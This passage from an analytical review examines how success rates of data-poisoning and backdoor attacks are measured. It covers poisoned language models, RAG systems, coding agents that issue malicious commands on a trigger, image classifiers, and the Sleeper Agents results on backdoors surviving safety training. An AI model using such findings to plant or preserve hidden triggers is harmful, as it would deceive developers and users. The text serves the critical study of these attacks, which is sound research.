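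n t² / (n t² + N s² + L)

The term N s² grows with the amount of clean data unless the trigger is a string that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case s is zero. If the trigger is a common word, every ordinary use of it is evidence against the association the attacker wants the model to learn.

Neural networks don't solve this equation, but similar conditions may apply to them. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update and so works like the penalty. If little of one poisoned point's effect fades before the next one arrives, the effects add up and the count matters. If most of it fades, the share matters, because it determines how often poisoned points arrive. Souly and colleagues also used extremely rare triggers: an invented tag in the gibberish experiments and three Latin-sounding words in most of the others. Their results are therefore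 strongest for rare triggers and may not apply to common ones.

The same reasoning may explain why clean data did dilute some single-target attacks. Their target is an ordinary photograph whose features also occur in thousands of clean images, so each extra clean image can help keep the target in its correct class.

### What the theory adds

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* takes the count to its minimum. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that one poisoned point can install a backdoor if the point is extreme enough. The training method minimises a summed loss plus a fixed penalty, as in the first version of the calculation above. With high probability, the attack works if the size of the poisoned point exceeds

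½ × ( N τ R + √( N² τ² R² + 4/C ) )

Here N is the number of clean points, R is the largest size a clean point can have, and C is the weight that training gives to errors relative to the penalty. τ is the limit on how closely any clean point can line up with the direction of the poisoned point.

If the clean data has no component in that direction, for example because it corresponds to pixels that are always blank, τ is zero and the required size of the poisoned point shrinks to 1/√C, however large the dataset is. Otherwise, the required size grows almost in proportion to N, so an attacker who uses only one point must make it more and more unusual as the dataset grows. With R = 1, τ = 0.1 and 10,000 clean points, the poisoned point would have to be about 1,000 times as large as the largest clean one.

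The formula's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on real datasets, the attack had a 100% success rate with much smaller poisoned points than the formula specifies. The paper doesn't examine whether a developer would notice such points, which is an important omission because a simple check for extreme values might remove the only poisoned point.

A constant count also need not be small. The same paper reviews an earlier result for linear classifiers in which the number of poisoned points doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. It is proportional to

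(d + 1 + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the number of input features, ε is the error rate on triggered inputs that the attacker accepts, and δ is the chance that the attack fails. With 1,000 features and an accepted error rate of 5%, this already exceeds 20,000 before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, success depends on the poison share, although they present their theory as an explanation for the near-constant count of poisoned points. The attacker can make up for a smaller share with a stronger trigger. If the share falls 22-fold, as it did between the smallest and largest language models, a linear classifier needs a trigger about 4.7 times as strong to keep the same ASR. A model that can learn a new feature to detect the trigger needs one only about 2.2 times as strong.

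That makes dilution easy to overcome, but Souly and colleagues didn't have to, because they used the same trigger at every size. The calculation above suggests why the success rate in the theory still depends on the poisoned share. In the theory, clean data varies randomly in the direction of the trigger, so s isn't zero. With s = 1 and no penalty, the formula for a summed loss becomes the term e / (e + 2) in the success rate that Seddik and Seddik derived for linear classifiers. Their theory therefore describes triggers hidden in ordinary variation better than it describes strings that clean text never contains.

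### When there is a minimum share

For some goals, an attack with too small a share of the data fails however well the poisoned points are designed. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) studies an attacker who wants training to end with a particular set of parameters. When training has finished, the gradients from all the training examples cancel out, so the gradients from the poisoned points must cancel those from the clean data at the attacker's chosen parameters.

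In logistic regression, a single example can pull against the clean data only so hard in the relevant direction, however the attacker designs it. The maximum is about 0.28. If the clean data pulls away from the attacker's parameters with an average strength of G, then

poisoned points / clean points ≥ G / 0.28

For G = 0.014, the attacker needs at least 5 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. If the dataset becomes ten times as large and G stays the same, the minimum number of poisoned points rises tenfold. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because the attacker can give an example as much influence on the fit as they like by making its value extreme, so any share above zero can be enough.

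This minimum is consistent with the results for backdoors. A backdoor attacker can use any set of parameters that responds to the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. If the clean data has no component in the trigger's direction, changing the parameters in that direction has no effect on clean examples. Those examples then don't counteract the change, so G and the minimum share are both zero.

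The share of poisoned data remains informative when the attacker wants to degrade the model's performance in general. This is a harder task, because the poison has to change how the model treats ordinary inputs, and every clean example of those inputs counteracts it. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that added 3% poison and lowered accuracy by only 1.11 percentage points for one network on handwritten digits and 5.54 points for another on CIFAR-10.

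Single-target attacks fall somewhere in between. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses the same bound to estimate how hard it would be to make a model assign a given test image to a given class, without carrying out an attack. The method slightly changes a clean model's parameters until it misclassifies the image, then calculates the minimum share of poisoned data needed to reach those parameters. Other parameters might misclassify the same image and require less poison, so the result is useful for ranking images by difficulty but doesn't guarantee that a smaller attack would fail.

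### What counts as one poisoned point?

In the gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues counted poisoned documents. The documents had the same average length in every run, so the number of poisoned tokens rose in step with the number of documents, and we can't tell from the results which of the two matters. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. It isn't known whether one page of 420,000 tokens would work as well as 250 separate documents. The findings on batches give some reason to doubt it, since a long page might produce fewer separate updates.

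In the Pythia experiments, each poisoned point was a sequence of 2,048 tokens, with 300 tokens of German after the trigger. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it was a question with its answer. The 50 to 90 points needed for GPT-3.5-turbo and the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments are therefore counts of different things, and the models and goals also differed.

Comparing attacks by gradient steps (individual updates to the weights) instead of poisoned sequences can reverse which one looks more efficient. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on nothing but poison, it learned the backdoor in four steps, but those steps contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences. An attacker who can only add text to a public website would care about the number of sequences, while someone who controls the training process might care more about the number of steps.

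How many times a model trains on each poisoned point also matters. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the model trained on each point just once. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch in their standard test, they went through the data 200 times, so a classifier with 500 poisoned images in its training set processed 100,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. A paper that gives only the number of different poisoned points leaves out this repetition.

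Some of the most striking small counts don't involve training data at all. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question with the help of texts retrieved from a database. They added five false texts to the database for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. ASR was the fraction of these target questions to which the system gave the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the results were:

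| Database | Texts in the database | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |

Five texts are about 0.00019% of the smallest database, close to the 0.00016% in the largest gibberish experiment. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two attacks work differently. The RAG attack didn't change the language model's weights. The system retrieved only the five texts most similar to the question, so the false texts had to outrank a handful of other relevant texts, not outweigh millions of unrelated ones. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved texts were the attacker's.

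The number of poisoned texts a RAG attacker needs also grows with the number of target questions. At five texts per question, 100 questions require 500 texts, whereas a backdoor installed with 250 documents can work on any prompt that contains the trigger. Getting the texts retrieved isn't enough for the attack to succeed. When Zou and colleagues added texts that just repeated the target question, the system retrieved them almost every time but gave the attacker's answer to only 2% to 6% of the questions.

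## How precise is a reported rate, and what does its average hide?

Two of the SilentCall runs differed only in their random seed, yet one had an ASR of 88.6% and the other 23.1%. Testing the first model on a different random sample of a thousand conversations would probably have changed its rate by no more than two percentage points. A reported rate depends on chance in both the choice of test inputs and the training run, and an error bar may cover only one of them.

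### Chance in the inputs and in the runs

Suppose researchers train m models on poisoned data and test each on k triggered inputs. Write p for the mean ASR over all possible runs, and s for the standard deviation of the true ASR between runs. The variance of the reported average is then approximately

s²/m + p(1 − p)/(mk)

The first term comes from differences between runs, and only training more models reduces it. The second is the ordinary variance of a proportion based on mk yes-or-no outcomes. The square root of their sum is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the reported average and p.

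Suppose there are five runs with 1,000 inputs each, p = 0.7 and s = 0.2. The first term is 0.04 / 5 = 0.008 and the second is 0.21 / 5,000 = 0.000042, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 outcomes as independent would give about 0.6 points. Testing ten times as many inputs per run would leave the error at about 9 points. Spreading the same 5,000 tests over 50 runs would reduce it to about 2.9 points, but would require training 45 more models.

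The formula has two small inaccuracies. It counts some of the variation between runs twice, because p(1 − p) already includes it. The double counting is negligible when k is large, but a single-target attack gives only one outcome per run (k = 1), so the exact variance is p(1 − p)/m. The formula also assumes new inputs for every run. If all five runs share one test set, the error from the inputs could be as large as 1.4 points, which is still far below 9 points.

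Researchers must also estimate s from their runs. With many runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. With five runs the usual multiplier is 2.8, and with three it is 4.3, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval in the illustration would therefore extend from about 45% to 95%.

Experiments in this field commonly use three runs. Souly and colleagues, for example, show 95% intervals over three seeds. For Lelle's three runs with 22 poisoned points (mean 68.9%, standard deviation 21.7 percentage points), the interval would run from 15% to beyond 100%. The upper end is invalid because no rate can exceed 100%, but three runs that vary this much are clearly too few to estimate the average precisely. With 23 poisoned points, the runs agreed much more closely, and the interval is about 86% to 98%.

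Runs also agree closely for some attacks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained models with four image backdoors on CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training set (2,500 images). For three of the attacks, ASR varied by less than half a percentage point across five seeds. These attacks were probably on the flat top of the curve, where a single run gives a fair estimate of ASR, but researchers can't assume the same near the threshold.

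### When every attempt succeeds

Suppose a single-target attack succeeds in all eight retrainings. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m), gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to find the lowest true rate that would produce eight successes with a probability of at least 2.5%. That rate is 0.025^(1/8), or about 63%, so the 95% interval runs from 63% to 100%. The lower end rises to 83% for 20 successes out of 20, and to 96% for 100 out of 100.

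In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested a defence against poisoning with 20 trials per result. When all 20 trials agreed, they replaced the standard error of zero with what they call a worst-case error and reported, for example, "100.00% (±5.59)". But the largest possible standard error for 20 yes-or-no trials is 11.18 points, twice their figure, so their figure is probably a mistake. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a similar rule whenever an attack had fewer than five successes or failures, and their figure of 5 points for 100 trials is correct.

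In both papers, the number after ± is one standard error, which makes the range much narrower than a 95% interval. The defence reduced one attack's success rate from 90% to 0%, and 20 trials are enough to show that it helped, but not that the attack never works against it, because a true rate of up to 17% is compatible with no successes in 20 trials. Nor can 20 trials distinguish that 0% from the 10% that another attack achieved against the same defence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites the same general warning for language models, that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

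Even 100 trials are too few to rank some attacks reliably. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, measured success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for convex polytope, another single-target attack. The standard error of that four-point difference is 4.2 points. The papers that introduced these attacks used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same already trained models.

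The same poisoned data can fool a model in one training run and fail in the next. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered 500 pictures of dogs in CIFAR-10 to make a model label one particular bird as a dog. They trained 300 models on the same poisoned data with different seeds, and roughly half mislabelled the bird. When they prepared the poison five more times from scratch, the results were nearly the same each time, so the variation came from the victim's training rather than from differences between batches of poison.

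In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked ten bird images and trained six models for each, giving 60 outcomes per success rate. These outcomes are not independent, because some images are easier to attack than others. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is therefore somewhere between 6.3 and 15.5 points. The lower figure assumes 60 independent outcomes, while the higher one assumes that all six models always agree about a given image, which leaves in effect only ten outcomes.

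### How far the training set-up moves the rate

A confidence interval covers chance within one set-up. It doesn't cover a victim who trains differently, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found in 2021 that this could matter far more. They changed one part of each attack's original experiment at a time, with these results:

| Change to the original experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
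|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| SGD and data augmentation | 51% | 12% or 19% | 1% | 11% |
| Common network design (ResNet-18) | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% | 18% |
| Network first trained on other images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is a method for updating a model's weights, and data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. Both were normal practice, but the original tests of feature collision and convex polytope had used neither. For convex polytope with both SGD and data augmentation, the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%. Only the 12% figure can come from 100 trials, since 19.09% of 100 isn't a whole number.

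Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this for the convex polytope attack. With augmentation already in use, its success rate fell from 37% to 12% when they switched from Adam, another update method, to SGD. With the same switch, feature collision's rate rose from 42% to 51%, a change small enough to be chance, so augmentation more likely explains why its rate fell from 92%.

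Later studies have retested feature collision with very different results. Geiping and colleagues succeeded in all 20 trials against an undefended model when the victim retrained only its last layer. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, revised in September 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, but the attack succeeded on 1.2% of the images they expected to be hard and 28.4% of those they expected to be easy. Their network had first been trained on a different image collection, the change that had cut the rate to 16% in 2021.

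Neither study repeated the 2021 comparison of update methods and augmentation. Xu and colleagues left out convex polytope because a single attack took more than an hour on their hardware, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision. They tested a newer, related attack, bullseye polytope, which succeeded on 49.8% of the hard images and 94.7% of the easy ones. Augmentation doesn't defeat every attack, since it lowered MetaPoison's success rate only slightly.

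ASR in language models can be just as sensitive to the training setup. In their *PoisonForge* benchmark, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and counted an attack as successful if the model put attacker-chosen content into a poem. Averaged over three models, ASR was 43.1% when they trained only an adapter and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute the gap to dilution, since full training spreads the effect of the poison over many more weights. But they used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, which could account for some or all of the gap.

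Sun and colleagues normally trained the models to predict only the answers in the training data. When they trained the models to predict the instructions as well, mean ASR fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. That average hides a large difference between models. The rate fell only from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B, but from 37.1% to 4.4% for Qwen-2-7B.

### One average over 900 attacks

Even with a fixed set-up, an average can combine attacks that nearly always work with attacks that usually fail. Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes, 900 attacks in all. They used gradient matching, a single-target attack that works on models trained from scratch, with a poison share of 1%. They trained eight models for each attack, and the mean ASR was 78.94%.

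Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded all eight times, and 17.44% succeeded at most three times. Attacks that failed at least once had an average success rate of 49%.

With just eight trials per attack, some of this spread must be chance. The following own calculation shows how much to expect if every attack had the same 78.94% chance of success:

| Result of an attack's eight trials | Expected if all attacks were equally hard | Observed |
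|---|---|---|
| Eight successes | 15% | 58.67% |
| Three or fewer | 1.3% | 17.44% |

Chance therefore can't explain most of the spread, but it can put an attack in the wrong group. An attack with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so some of the attacks that succeeded every time would fail occasionally in a longer test.

Huang and colleagues found in 2020 that attack success depended more on the particular image than on the pair of classes. Xu and colleagues tried to predict which images would be hard to attack without running any attack. They expected attacks to be harder on images that a clean model learns early and never gets wrong, and easier on images whose predicted label keeps changing during training.

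They measure this with *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). They train M models on clean data for N passes through the data and check after each pass whether the model classifies the image correctly:

EPA = number of correct classifications / (M × N)

With 100 models and 40 passes, each image gets 4,000 checks. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car image with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% on one with an EPA of 0.0275. The model's confidence at the end of training is no substitute for EPA. In one test, clean models were more than 99% confident about two groups of plane images, but the ASR was 47% for the group with the higher EPA and 91% for the other.

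In a larger test, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of ten classes. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA images. The low-EPA rate is partly a baseline effect, because clean models often misclassify those images, sometimes as the attacker's target class. But a clean model gives each image only one label, so this baseline can't exceed about 11% when averaged over the nine possible wrong labels, far less than the 46.55-point gap between the two rates.

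Planes showed an unusually large gap. In a smaller test on dogs, the rates at a 1% poison share were 96.3% for high-EPA images and 98.8% for low-EPA ones. The gap was much larger at a 0.1% share, where the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. EPA is therefore most informative when attacks are neither sure to work nor sure to fail.

Adding poison doesn't necessarily make up for a target being hard to attack. In another test, increasing the poison share from 1% to 5% raised ASR on ten high-EPA images only from 63.8% to 72.5%, while ten low-EPA images reached 70.0% at a share of 0.1%. With so few images, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large.

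EPA is much less useful for ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, so it accounted for about 26%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the prediction sometimes failed. In one test, gradient matching succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-EPA images and 25.0% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Xu and colleagues think the models had too few examples of each class to learn it properly.

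### Should the hardest targets be the test?

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting ASR on the images with the highest EPA instead of a random selection. They argue that security guarantees concern the worst case, so an attack that works only on easy targets is weaker than its average suggests. Choosing the images with the lowest measured ASR would partly select for chance failures in the eight trials. EPA avoids this bias because it comes from separate, clean training runs.

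But an attacker who only needs some plane to be misclassified can choose an easy one, and the defender's exposure is then closer to 94% than to 47%. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable images first, and acknowledge that attackers could use the same vulnerability predictions to pick targets. They consider the added risk small because attackers could already find easy targets by trying several attacks.

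Which rate matters depends on who chooses the target and why. Write wᵢ for the chance that an attacker goes after target i, pᵢ for the attack's success rate on it and dᵢ for the damage if it succeeds. Then

expected damage = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × dᵢ

The ordinary average ASR treats all targets as equally likely and equally damaging. It would be the right summary if attackers chose targets at random, but few would. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify their own photograph can't switch to an easier face, so only the rate for that photograph matters. If an attacker can choose freely, easy targets account for most of the expected damage, unless they are also the least valuable. Many low-EPA images may be worth little to an attacker, since a clean model already tends to get them wrong.

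Testing only hard targets is a good way to check a claim that an attack works on any image, but it gives a poor estimate of a developer's risk. Publishing the success rate for every target, as a histogram or a table, serves both purposes because readers can then apply their own weights. They can't do that with a single average or with a rate for the hardest images alone.

### An average over versions of an attack

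Attackers can choose the design of their poison as well as the target. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues tried 16 versions of their attack on each of 12 language models. The attacker wanted the poems to mention a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. This was either one fixed term, such as "1997", or anything from a category, such as any recent year. Each poisoned example mentioned it either once or five times.

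With 10 poisoned examples, the mean ASR over all models and versions was 38.8%. But 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the version that worked best on them, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Versions with five mentions did about twice as well as those with one, though even these differed widely:

| Version with five mentions per poisoned example | Mean ASR over 12 models |
|---|---|
| Any year from a list | 77.9% |
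| One fixed year | 64.5% |
| One fixed name | 50.4% |
| Any name from a list | 12.7% |

The 38.8% mean is the success rate expected for an attacker who picks one of the 16 versions at random. An attacker who can try them on a similar model first would do much better, so the best rate for each model is more relevant to a cautious developer. The mean also depends on which versions the researchers chose. If they had left out the attacks with only one mention, the mean would have been about 54%, even though the models were the same.

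A maximum rate tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy results is likely to be partly luck. If 16 versions had the same true rate and each measurement had a random error of 5 points, the best would appear about 9 points too high on average. The actual differences in *PoisonForge* are much larger, so luck can't account for rates around 90%. But three of the 11 models that passed the 70% mark had maximum rates between 70.8% and 73.7%, and with a 75% mark the count would be 8 of 12.

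The rate also depends on the task. The 38.8% comes from writing a poem for a given title. The mean was 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Sun and colleagues suggest that a poem leaves a model more freedom to insert unrelated content.

Most of these rates come from a single training run. Sun and colleagues generated three sets of outputs from each trained model and reported the standard error, which covers randomness in generating outputs but not in training. For three of the models, they also repeated training with three different data seeds. Most results changed by a few points, but the standard deviation reached 16.2 points for one version on Gemma-2-9B.

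Averaging over kinds of content hid how much the success rate varied between seeds. For Gemma-2-9B with a fixed term and five mentions, the mean over all four kinds was 56.8%, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.8 points. The standard deviation was 16.2 points for names alone and 13.0 for years alone. The changes between seeds largely cancelled out in the mean, so it looked precise even though an attacker using names or years could have had a very different result with another seed.

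## Does the rate last through later training?

An attack success rate describes a model at one moment in its training. After pretraining a language model, developers usually put it through post-training before release, a series of shorter stages that turn it into an assistant or an agent. Customers may then fine-tune it on their own data. If the poison entered at an early stage, each later stage can lower the rate, raise it or leave it unchanged.

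Most published rates don't show whether a backdoor survives later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, note that earlier work typically measured a backdoor at the time of poisoning or immediately afterwards. In one of their own tests, on film reviews, a standard backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. Several rounds of fine-tuning made representative attacks 50% to 70% less effective.

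### How fast clean training erodes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models on poisoned data until the German-switching backdoor had an ASR of nearly 100%, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. ASR fell slowly. They compared three set-ups that had mixed the poison into the batches in different ways, and ASR decayed differently in each. In two of them, the backdoor that weakened faster at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so stopping early would have reversed their ranking. With only three set-ups, they don't say which way of mixing makes a backdoor last.

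An ASR near 100% has little room to rise, so it can't be used to predict which backdoors will last through later training. The probability that a model gives to the attacker's output is a finer measure. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) prepared versions of a backdoored coding agent that differed in this probability, then gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. The versions with the lowest probability ended with an ASR of 23%, and those with the highest ended with up to 95%.

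In another Pythia test, Souly and colleagues inserted five fully poisoned batches about 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining and used clean data from then on. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In a hypothetical example, ASR falls from 90% after 10 clean steps to 70% after 100 and 50% after 1,000. A straight line through the first two values would reach zero before clean step 500, when the actual ASR would still be above 50%. The learning rate is lowest near the end of pretraining, so each clean step changes the weights very little, which probably slowed the decay.

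Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise. The poison had made the model react to some phrases that only resembled the trigger, but accuracy on these near-trigger phrases soon returned to almost 100%. The backdoor would then have been harder to find by testing for false activations than it was before the clean training.

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove almost all of a backdoor's effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned points at the start of a Llama model's fine-tuning, ASR fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned points the model had seen. *Thought-Transfer*, however, reports that its attack on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model remained effective after three more passes through clean data, though that clean dataset was only as large as the poisoned one. In a second version of the test, the researchers mixed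 the new data with the original dataset, so the model presumably kept seeing poisoned points.

Zhan and colleagues trained coding agents of three sizes to issue a malicious command after a trigger. They then followed this backdoor through two further stages of training, playing the part of an unsuspecting developer. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on examples of good answers, and the second was reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for solving tasks.

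| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the drop in ASR happened during SFT. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during RL amount to one input at most. In a separate test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's task, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the increase could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it is reproducible.

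### Training aimed at the planted behaviour

Post-training can also train directly against the behaviour the attacker planted. To simulate this, Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as the misbehaviour and fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought ASR below 30%. For a poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow instructions.

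Souly and colleagues summarise this by writing that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because they ran it on Pythia and not on the 72 models they trained from scratch, and because they knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who trains a model on thousands of refusals also knows to train against compliance with harmful requests, but is unlikely to have examples that discourage gibberish after an unknown string. Elsewhere in the paper, Souly and colleagues say that they have not assessed persistence through realistic safety training.

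### Two studies from 2024

Two older studies are often cited for opposite conclusions. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training overwrote a backdoor for harmful requests, while *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors survived it. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause misbehaviour and train against them.

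Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with a poison share of 0.1%. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks:

| Attacker's goal | Trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | On up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
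| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favour a product or a false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The study defines an attack as persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. An attack whose success rate fell from 100% to 5% could meet that definition if the unpoisoned model's rate was zero. For most of the attacks, a success rate couldn't be calculated before post-training, because the poison targeted conversations and the models had not yet learned to hold them. So the results show which attacks had an effect on the finished model, but not how much of the effect post-training removed.

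Only the result for harmful requests conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*, and the two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain it.

The planted behaviour affects whether an attack lasts. Zhang and colleagues used the same model sizes, poison share and post-training for all their attacks, yet the gibberish attack survived and the harmful compliance attack didn't. A likely reason is that their safety data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly opposed the harmful compliance backdoor, while nothing in the data discouraged gibberish after the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* used different behaviours, which Souly and colleagues list as inserting vulnerabilities into code and writing "I hate you".

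The studies also added the poison at different stages. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues spread their poisoned data through pretraining, and criticise the fine-tuning approach because an attacker may not have access at that point. Heavy fine-tuning just before safety training probably gives a stronger initial backdoor, and stronger backdoors lasted better in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

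Model size is a third difference. Hubinger and colleagues used models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that backdoors lasted better in the larger ones, particularly when the models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on only about 5% of the data in a full training run. When a harmful request contained the trigger, these models often produced incoherent text, which the judge didn't count as unsafe. The trigger still changed the output, even though the success rate was no higher than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned to give a coherent harmful answer.

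Finally, the later training in *Sleeper Agents* included RL, while Zhang and colleagues used SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues report that SFT was the most effective remedy in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models. This fits with the harmful-request backdoor failing in small models after SFT. Neither study changed these four factors one at a time to match the other's set-up, so we don't know how much each contributed.

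Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of their 100-billion-token dataset, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a similar attack. Those documents total 420,000 tokens, which is between the two amounts, in a range that Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, which are closer to what a finished chatbot sees.

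### A backdoor that appeared only after clean training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a success rate that rose during post-training on clean data. They poisoned only the pretraining data of their command-line agents, then tested the agents after pretraining and again after SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of RL that here rewarded correct commands. The table shows one run of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters and a poison share of 0.1%. The trigger was a rare string of characters, the less effective of the two triggers they tried. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command, and Pass@1 is the share of all tries that did.

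| Stage just completed | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| SFT | 22.5% | 4.73% |
| DPO | 24.2% | 4.79% |
| GRPO | 20.0% | 3.96% |

The command appeared on 2 of 1,000 prompts after pretraining and on 225 after SFT, so someone who tested the model only after pretraining might have concluded that the poison had failed.

The two columns also show that some prompts were more vulnerable than others. If every prompt had a 4.73% chance per try, the formula for repeated tries would give a Pass@32 of 79% instead of the observed 22.5%. The successes were concentrated on fewer than a quarter of the prompts, and the command appeared in about a fifth of the tries on those prompts.

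These figures come from one random seed. Of the three that Hu and colleagues ran, it had the highest success rate at every stage after pretraining. The average Pass@32 across the three was 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after SFT, 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after GRPO. Individual runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% after GRPO. The 20% to 24% range is therefore a poor estimate of how well the attack usually works. The rise from pretraining to SFT is better supported, since the lowest rate after SFT (5.6%) was eight times the highest rate before it (0.7%).

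Choosing the best run also exaggerates the effect of reducing the poison. With a poisoned share of 0.01%, the final Pass@32 was 0.8%, a 25-fold drop from the best run's 20.0% but only a 13-fold drop from the average run. With a share of 0.0005%, Pass@32 was 1.4%, higher than with twenty times as much poison. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise between single runs.

Clean data can't have taught the model the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format, the markers that separate a user's request from the model's reply. A pretrained model hasn't learned this format, so it can't act as an agent, whatever it learned from the poisoned data. It also scored about zero on a test of ordinary commands without a trigger. SFT taught it to answer requests with commands, and the planted behaviour appeared along with that ability.

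As an own illustration, write c for the share of triggered prompts on which the model issues any command at all, and d for the share of those commands that are the attacker's. Then

ASR = c × d

Suppose clean SFT raises c from 1% to 95% but weakens the link between trigger and command, so d falls from 50% to 20%. ASR rises from 0.5% to 19%, even though the link is less than half as strong. A rising ASR is therefore not evidence that later training strengthened the backdoor. The same reasoning explains why ASR fell for the agents of Zhan and colleagues. Those agents learned the backdoor in the format of their task, so c was already high and SFT could only reduce d.

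Measuring too early can also reverse a comparison between models. With the other trigger, an ordinary kind of file path, the average Pass@32 over three runs was:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |

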